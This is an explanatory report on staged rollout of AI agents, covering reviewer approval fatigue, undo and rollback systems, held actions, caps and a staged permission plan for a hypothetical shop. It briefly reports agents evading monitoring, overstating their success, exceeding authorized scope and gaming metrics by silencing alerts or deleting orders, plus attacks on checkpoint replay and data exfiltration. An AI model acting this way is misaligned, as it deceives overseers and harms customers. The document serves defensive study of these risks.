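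A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people approve without reading. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented to them, which suggests that they read some requests carefully.

Better evidence comes from an experiment with planted commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

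The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, but they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic published the result to justify changing its product's default, so outside researchers should repeat the test. These factors don't explain the decline over a session as easily, and such a decline would be expected with approval fatigue.

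Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often harm occurs in ordinary use. People who choose auto mode may also do different work.

Rejected requests are therefore a poor failure signal for a canary. Suppose the shop's clerks review 1,000 refund requests during the canary, and ten are badly wrong. If the clerks reject 3% of all requests and catch 13.6% of the bad ones, only one or two of their roughly 30 rejections would be bad requests. If they were as tired as the testers were late in a session, they would approve all ten bad requests about 60% of the time. The engineers would then see a normal rejection rate and widen the release.

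The shop can measure directly how carefully its clerks review the agent's proposals. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends testing reviewers with proposals that contain a material error, which the system blocks before they take effect. It also recommends recording how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and whether their screen shows the consequences. If approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy than its configuration indicates. A shop whose clerks caught only 14 of 100 faulty refunds planted as a test should plan its rollout as if most refunds had no reviewer.

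### Autonomy that grows without a release

Users can also remove the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% had rules that were nearly as permissive, though it doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or of those with rules. It also found that 62% of users had at some point turned off the prompts or told Claude not to ask again, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

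OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, offers similar choices. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain that users who tired of frequent approvals previously had only one alternative, a mode with full access and less oversight. OpenAI has since added automated review, and sessions that use it stop for a person roughly 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval.

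A staged rollout doesn't control this part of exposure. Suppose a company sells an agent and raises its traffic share from 5% to 10%, while the share of sessions with automatic approval rises from 20% to 40% as customers gain experience. Sessions that run without approval go from

$$0.05 \times 0.20 = 1\% \quad\text{to}\quad 0.10 \times 0.40 = 4\%$$

of all sessions. The rollout dashboard shows that exposure has doubled, but unsupervised exposure has quadrupled. The growth would also continue after the release reached everyone, when the team had stopped watching for it.

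A two-day canary is too short to capture how users' supervision changes. At five sessions a day, it covers ten sessions per user, while reaching 750 sessions takes 150 days. If the canary consists of new users, the company sees its agent under closer supervision than it will get later. If it consists of existing users, the rules they wrote for the old version apply to the new model from the first day, without anyone reviewing them.

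The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can deliberately choose an agent's level of autonomy, separately from how capable it is. The usage data support this only in part. Developers set the default and the available options, but users choose among them. The shop could remove the "don't ask again" button from its clerks' screens. A company that sells to programmers has less control, because programmers who get too many prompts may switch off the checks altogether. Anthropic reports that engineers at Gusto, one of its customers, were moving toward doing this before Gusto adopted auto mode.

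Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers from August 14, but left it optional for large organizations while their administrators reviewed the change. In October it announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow. Anthropic thus released autonomy in stages, by type of customer. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules users have written, so it adds a check for people who had turned off the prompts. For people who had read every request, Anthropic concedes that it is arguably a step backward, since an early version missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

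Other products give users fewer ways to supervise agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents 30 agents, places chat assistants at levels 1 to 3 on a five-level scale of autonomy and browser agents at levels 4 and 5, where the user mostly watches. Only five of the 30 have a mode for watching critical actions as they happen. Twelve either don't let users monitor their usage or notify users only when they reach a limit.

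Tool downloads are also good evidence that developers are giving agents more power to act. Stein, at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, classified 177,436 tools published for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Tools that change things, rather than read or analyze them, rose from 27% of usage in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein measured usage by downloads, which were available for only about a fifth of the tool packages and don't show whether an agent used a tool or how many actions it took. Claude did the classifying here too, and 14 human checkers agreed with it 81% of the time.

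### Harm that appears after the session

None of these data sets tracks the consequences of an agent's actions. Anthropic says in its June report that it can't observe real-world outcomes, such as whether anyone uses the code Claude wrote. The report also leaves out sessions that run without a user present, which make up a substantial share of activity and in which nobody can interrupt the agent. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of the remaining sessions spent operating software, such as deploying it or running data pipelines, grew from 14% to 21%. Mistakes in that work are more likely to affect other people than mistakes in an unfinished program.

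Baumann and colleagues come closer to measuring harm, because they could inspect the code that developers kept. In sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of that code, an automatic scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 where people wrote all of it. The share of these sessions rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. The projects may differ in other ways, and a weakness does no harm until someone exploits it. But a user who approves each command may not notice a flaw in the finished code, and the flaw can remain for months after the agent's canary has ended.

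Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis of the same published sessions by the research organization Transluce, which found that agents severely evaded monitoring in 1.9% of them and overstated their success in 1.8%. At that 1.8% rate, a canary of 1,000 sessions would contain about 18 in which the agent reported more success than it had achieved.

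## Tests of alternatives: undo layers, delayed execution and staged permissions

A team that can't detect an agent's failures before it widens a release can instead make the agent's actions easier to undo, delay their effects, or limit how much each action can do. Researchers have built several undo systems for agents and tested some of them. The evidence for delays, caps and staged permissions is much thinner.

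### Pairing each action with an undo

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed that people check an agent's results afterward instead of approving each command beforehand, because results are often easier to judge than commands. This is safe only if the person can reverse a bad result, so the software looks for an undo action for each action.

When the shop's agent posts a message in the staff chat, the software looks in a table for a known way to undo that action. If it finds none, the language model writes one, and the table later records whether it worked. Patil and colleagues accept that the model may be wrong once for each new kind of action, which is tolerable for a chat message but not for the order history. A developer who needs a guarantee can fill in the table by hand and allow only the actions in it.

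GoEX offers two ways to undo database changes. It can hold a transaction open until a person confirms the result, which guarantees that the change can be undone but slows the database and may make other users wait. Or the model can write a reverse command, which the software first tries on a small mock database, though that database may lack the records that would make the command fail. Sent email can't be recalled, so GoEX only limits which accounts the agent can reach. Patil and colleagues described a design and published no benchmark results.

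### An undo stack for repairing cloud services

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, tested an undo system for agents that repair faulty cloud services without human help. Each repair attempt works like a transaction:

1. The repair agent takes a lock, so no other agent can change the service.
2. It records the state of the service.
3. It runs at most 20 commands. The software puts each change on a stack, together with the state before it.
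4. It calculates how bad the fault is now.
5. If the fault is no worse than at the start, the changes stay. Otherwise an undo agent works back through the stack and restores each earlier state.

The severity score in the fourth step is

$$\mu = w_1 A + w_2 V + w_3 L$$

where *A* is the number of active alerts, *V* the number of broken service commitments, *L* the number of unhealthy machines, and the *w*s are weights. In one example, severity starts at 15, a faulty program version raises it to 30, and the undo brings it back to 15.

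STRATUS repaired faults at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents on two benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3. Chen and colleagues attribute much of this improvement to the agent's ability to undo a repair and try another. They also prove that severity is never higher after an attempt than before it. The proof assumes that the undo restores the earlier state exactly and that only one agent writes at a time. It also covers only what other agents can observe between attempts. Customers using the service during a failed attempt still experience a severity of 30.

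The software refuses any action it can't undo, or replaces it with one it can, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Cloud platforms make this easier because they keep a written description of the state each service should be in. Chen and colleagues concede that perfect undo remains difficult for data inside applications and for dealings with outside systems. Most of the shop's refunds and emails fall into these categories.

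Undo also can't replace a correct diagnosis. *SREGym* (2026), a later benchmark for such agents, found that repairs succeeded 68% to 89% of the time after a correct diagnosis and 22% to 62% after a wrong one, depending on the agent. STRATUS running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 1.88 attempts when its diagnosis was right and 3.82 when it was wrong. A cloud service can tolerate extra attempts, but at the shop each one could be another refund or email to the customer.

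### Restoring an agent that has already acted

Other systems return the agent itself to an earlier point. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and working environment together, and lets it keep what it learned from the failed attempt. This suits a coding agent whose work stays on one machine. For remote changes, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes Planarian, which records a compensating action for each change and runs these actions on rollback, much like a saga. This works only if the compensating actions exist and succeed.

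*Atomix* (2026) compares two systems under injected faults. The one that restored a checkpoint and replayed the work let irreversible effects escape in 200 of 500 trials, while the one that treated tool calls as transactions let none escape. In a test that combined several kinds of stress with a 30% fault rate, the transactional system finished 65% of runs cleanly, compared with 25% for checkpoint and replay, which sent an irreversible confirmation again when it retried. At a 10% fault rate, the two systems completed about the same share of tasks, so a benchmark that counted only completed tasks would have missed the difference. By the rule of three, the transactional system's true escape rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.6%.

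*POLAR* (2026) moves the check to before the action. Its software searches for a sequence of steps that would reverse a proposed call and rejects the call if reversal looks too difficult. Its developers tested a version that checked these steps against the current state without fully simulating the state after the call. That version could therefore approve a credit that becomes hard to reverse once the customer has spent it.

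Rollback is still uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, found it to be the rarest capability examined, with rollback of outside effects such as payments rarer still. The survey also points out that a system can't repair the consequences of a bad record unless it logged which record led to each action at the time it acted. If a false note on the carrier's status led to 30 refunds, the shop needs a log that connects the note to those refunds.

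### Undo after somebody else's change

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested ways to undo an agent's edit after someone has edited the same file. Restoring the whole file from a copy saved before the agent's edit erased the later edit every time. A merge that compared the versions removed the agent's edit and kept the later one if the two were in separate paragraphs. If they were on the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. When the software couldn't save a copy beforehand, it blocked the agent's edit.

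They also tested a conditional undo on a small database. It restored the old value only if the record still held the value the agent had written. The shop could use this for delivery addresses, where subtraction doesn't work. If the agent enters a wrong address and the customer corrects it before the undo runs, the undo changes nothing. These were small local tests in which only one program wrote at a time.

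### Holding an action before it takes effect

If the shop holds a refund for a day before issuing it, it can cancel the refund during that day. The agent places the refund in a queue, and a separate program issues it when the day is up. If the engineers roll back the agent, they can also cancel any refunds still in the queue.

How much this saves depends on how long the fault has been running. If a faulty version acts at a steady rate for *T* hours before rollback and the hold lasts *h* hours, the share of its actions the shop can still cancel is

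$$\min\left(1, \frac{h}{T}\right)$$

The version that misread "held at depot" issued 400 refunds over about 72 hours, 40 of them by mistake. A 24-hour hold would have left about 133 in the queue, including 13 of the mistaken refunds.

Checks during the hold can catch more mistakes. Suppose clerks review queued refunds and find a mistake after six hours on average, with the same chance of finding it in each hour. They would find 98% of mistakes within the 24-hour hold, while customers' complaints, which take 14 days on average, would reveal 7%. The program can also check the facts again just before it pays. In the earlier example, the customer's lamp arrived on Tuesday, the day after the agent called it lost, so the program might have canceled the refund if it had checked the carrier's data again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes one design of this kind, in which a service rejects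 outdated proposals just before they take effect and sends the rest through an outbox that guards against duplicates.

Holding actions also creates problems. The agent must be able to see that a refund is pending, or it may issue another. It also can't tell the customer that the money is on its way until the shop is sure. Holding an email that asks the customer a question for a day would delay the whole case, so the shop would have to sort emails by purpose. For deletions, a recycle bin is better than a hold, because the customer sees the account close at once and the shop can still restore it.

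Delaying an agent's actions is mostly a proposal so far. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists six ways to interrupt an agent: deferring an action, pausing it, asking a person, narrowing the agent's permissions, changing the action and rolling it back. Tallam tested only the program that makes these decisions, not a live agent. Each decision took a few microseconds, a negligible amount of computing time, but the test did not measure how many mistakes a delay would catch or how customers would react.

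### Caps on value and number

A traffic canary limits harm only if the damage each conversation can do is capped. For example, the delete tool could accept only one order at a time, and only an order that belongs to the customer in the conversation. If restoring a deleted order from the bin costs $5, a 1,000-conversation canary that deletes one order each time would cost at most $5,000, which is what the shop meant to risk. Without the cap, a single conversation could cost $2 million.

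Caps on money are looser because they have to leave room for ordinary business. At the refund rate in the lamp example, a 5% canary would issue about 133 refunds a day, or about $8,000 at $60 each, so the shop might set a daily cap of $10,000. That cap would stop a sudden burst of refunds but not an agent that gets a tenth of its refunds wrong, because the roughly $800 a day in wrong refunds is part of the usual total.

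The shop should enforce caps in the payment system, where the agent can't change them. It should also count refunds by order, by customer and across all copies of the agent. Otherwise an agent could split one large refund into several small ones, or many copies could each stay within their own limit but together exceed the shop's.

### Sorting permissions by how well the shop can undo them

Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools for agents into five classes and proposed a rule for each. The examples from the shop are added here:

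| Class | Example at the shop | Proposed rule | Share of tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Look up an order | Act alone | 62% |
| Restorable | Edit an internal note after saving the old text | Act, then notify | 6% |
| Compensable | Refund $60 | Ask, or stay within a budget approved in advance | 3% |
| Hard to recover | Change who can open an account | Ask every time | 7% |
| Irreversible | Send a customer's address to someone else | Never act alone | 21% |

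These classes offer a natural order for widening permissions, but the labels are uncertain. Sufi rated 148 of the tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had suggested. Only 75 ratings matched the original labels, and Sufi placed 67 of the other 73 tools in a less reversible class. The class also depends on circumstances. For example, closing a browser tab with an unsaved draft was recoverable in some browsers but not in others.

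Asking a person about everything except the first two classes would take a lot of staff time. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules, with no approved budget, to recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found that the software would have asked an average of 1.57 times per ordinary run. At 10,000 conversations a day, the shop's clerks would face about 15,700 requests. At a minute each, that is full-time work for 33 people, who would probably soon approve requests without reading them. The scheme therefore needs a budget for small refunds, so that clerks have time for the few requests that matter.

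Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, reviewed research on agents that run networks and computer systems. They found fairly strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, and much less complete evidence for agents that make changes. They propose a contract for each level of autonomy that specifies the permitted tools, required evidence, independent checks, spending limits and rollback duties. They also separate drafting a change from carrying it out, which gives a team a stage between reading a system and changing it.

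### Evidence-governed updates

Lonkar proposes a stricter test for updates that an agent writes for itself, such as a new prompt. An update passes through four states:

- **Candidate.** The team freezes the update, so nobody can adjust it during testing.
- **Audit-passed.** The update does well enough on fresh cases and meets fixed rules, for instance on permissions.
- **Canary.** It runs with limited exposure. The team sets the conditions for stopping in advance and names who can stop it.
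- **Committed.** It becomes the agent's normal configuration.

The audit corrects for an automatic judge that favors the new version. Scores run from 0 to 1. On *n* cases, the judge compares the new version with the old one, and $\bar d$ is the average advantage it reports. On another *m* cases, a more trusted method, such as a panel of clerks, makes the same comparison, and $\bar w$ is the average amount by which the judge overstates the advantage. A cautious estimate of the real improvement is then

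$$\bar d - \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/e)}{n}} - \bar w - \sqrt{\frac{8\ln(1/c)}{m}}$$

where *e* and *c* are the accepted chances of error in the two samples. The estimate has to exceed a set margin on at least one main goal. On every protected ability, such as following refund policy, it must not fall too far below a fixed reference version. The fixed reference matters because, if each update could lose two points against the one before it, ten updates could lose 20.

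To detect a gap of 0.1 on one measure, the audit needs 84,564 cases for the first update and 158,247 for the tenth, according to Lonkar's formula. Of the cases for the first update, 67,651 are for checking the judge, which would take clerks about 2,250 hours at two minutes a case. The shop could accept a wider margin, but then it might approve updates that do slightly worse.

Lonkar tested the statistics in a simulation with invented updates. When the judge overstated improvement by 0.25, a gate without the correction accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 campaigns, and the corrected gate accepted no harmful updates. But when the cases used to check the judge were unrepresentative, the corrected gate accepted a harmful update in all 3,000 campaigns.

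If a canary fails, the team restores the old configuration and runs compensating actions where it can. Restoring a configuration does not reverse external effects, as Lonkar notes, so the four states control only which version runs next. Because an average score can hide a rare catastrophe, Lonkar recommends a separate hard limit for such events.

*Governed Capability Evolution* tested a similar sequence on a simulated robot over six rounds of upgrades. Installing every upgrade directly gave 72.9% task success, but 60% of activations were unsafe by the last round. The staged process achieved 67.4% success with no unsafe activations. Running a new version in shadow revealed 40% of the regressions that sandbox tests alone had not shown. Even in simulation, rollback succeeded in only 79.8% of cases where behavior drifted after activation.

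### How OpenAI staged access to Astra

OpenAI staged the release of GPT-6 Astra by audience and by what the model would do. *Path to Astra* (2026) identified it as OpenAI's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity risk. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. OpenAI began the wider rollout on September 3 with a limited set of organizations and planned to add paying ChatGPT users within days. The version for these organizations and users refuses advanced cyber requests.

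Refusal is a weaker limit than a missing tool. Astra still has the ability that OpenAI is withholding, and the UK institute's simulated attacks showed what it could do with the filters off. The shop's agent, by contrast, can't delete an order until the shop connects the delete tool.

OpenAI then dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Because the model had not been publicly released, there were no customers to protect by rollback. By December the UK institute was testing a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

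### A staged plan for the shop

The shop could widen its agent's permissions in the order below, starting with 5% of traffic. The agent moves to the next row only after it meets the evidence requirement.

| Permission | Worst effect | Way back | Evidence required to move on | Step down if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the customer's own orders and draft replies | A clerk sends a wrong draft | The clerk corrects it before sending | Clerks read 1,000 drafts and catch most errors planted as a test | Clerks miss more than a fifth of planted errors |
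| Write internal notes | A false note misleads other agents | Restore the old text if nobody has changed it since | 3,000 notes with none harmful, and a successful practice restore | A note repeats instructions from outside text |
| Refund up to $60 per order after a 24-hour hold | $60 lost on each order | Cancel during the hold, or ask the customer to repay | Clerks check 300 refunds and find none wrong; paid attackers fail | Over 1% of refunds are wrong, or the total reaches the daily cap |
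| Email the customer in the conversation from fixed templates | The customer acts on a false statement | Send a correction | 3,000 emails with no disclosure; paid attackers fail again | One email contains another person's data |
| Close an account at its owner's request, keeping the records for 90 days | One customer loses an account and its records | Restore from the bin | 300 closures that the owners confirm; tests with unsolvable tickets | One closure that nobody requested |
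| Delete in bulk, or send data to third parties | Loss of the order history, or a disclosure | None reliable | No feasible amount, so a clerk keeps this permission | Not applicable |

Permission to close accounts comes last because the earlier rows give the least evidence about how the agent would use it, even though a bin makes closing an account easier to reverse than sending an email. To step down, the engineers remove the permission that caused trouble and cancel any held actions that used it. They can do this within minutes, without deciding whether the model, the prompt or a customer's message was at fault.

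Collecting the evidence takes time because the shop has to count uses of the new permission, and most conversations don't use it. If one conversation in 100 is a request to close an account, the agent would handle five a day at 5% of traffic and need 60 days to reach 300. The other rows would add about 17 days, for a total of 11 weeks. Because caps and the bin limit the damage, the shop could reasonably raise the traffic share to 20% for that row and finish it in 15 days.

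A strict standard can also reject a good agent. An agent that makes a mistake in one of every 1,000 refunds has a 26% chance of making at least one mistake in 300 refunds. The shop could allow one refund mistake, since it can usually recover the money, but it shouldn't allow a disclosure in the emails. A new model should go through the rows again, so an 11-week plan would never finish if the supplier replaced its model every two months. The shop could shorten the early rows for a new model by replaying old conversations, and spend its time on refunds, emails and closures.

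Experiments give some support to this plan's conditional restores, shadow runs and transactional tool calls, but they used small examples or simulations. The hold times, caps and order of permissions are based on arithmetic and reasoning, and the figures in the table are illustrative.

### What attackers could still do

A $60 cap per order doesn't limit the number of orders, so someone with 50 accounts and 50 false claims could collect $3,000. The daily cap limits the total, but an attacker who reaches it also blocks refunds for honest customers until the next day. Under the step-down rules, anyone who provokes one bad email can get the agent's email permission removed, though this harms the shop much less than a continuing leak would.

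Attackers can target the undo system. *ACRFence* (2026) describes attacks that exploit how an agent restarts from a checkpoint and can make it repeat a payment it has already sent. None of the 12 agent frameworks it examined guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once. The proposed defense keeps a log of irreversible effects and checks it after every restart. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that this works only for effects that somebody has identified as irreversible.

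No undo system can take back a disclosure, so the shop has to stop it beforehand. Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule that treats outgoing actions as irreversible once the agent has read any data in the session, unless every destination is on an approved list. The rule would have paused the agent for a person's approval in all 29 recorded attacks where they could identify the harmful action. A simpler rule requiring approval before any change would have done so in 18. Their rule added only nine requests across 1,209 ordinary runs. It did better only because it treated a web page visit as a possible leak, and the attackers had no chance to adapt to the rule. The shop's agent reads an order in almost every conversation, so a clerk would have to approve nearly every email unless the shop put the customer's address on the approved list.

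### When a harmful plan looks like success

Undo helps only if something triggers it. STRATUS undoes a repair only if the severity score rises, and that score counts alerts. An agent that switched off an alert without fixing the fault would lower the score, so STRATUS would keep the change. Chen and colleagues restrict what their agents may do, which should block some plans like this, but they acknowledge that their rules may not catch every destructive action.

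The shop would have the same problem if its agent closed tickets by deleting orders, because the count of closed tickets would rise and nobody would press undo. The staged plan reduces this risk by limiting each closure to an account whose owner has asked for it. The shop should also stop counting a ticket as solved when its order has been deleted, so the agent has no reason to delete it.
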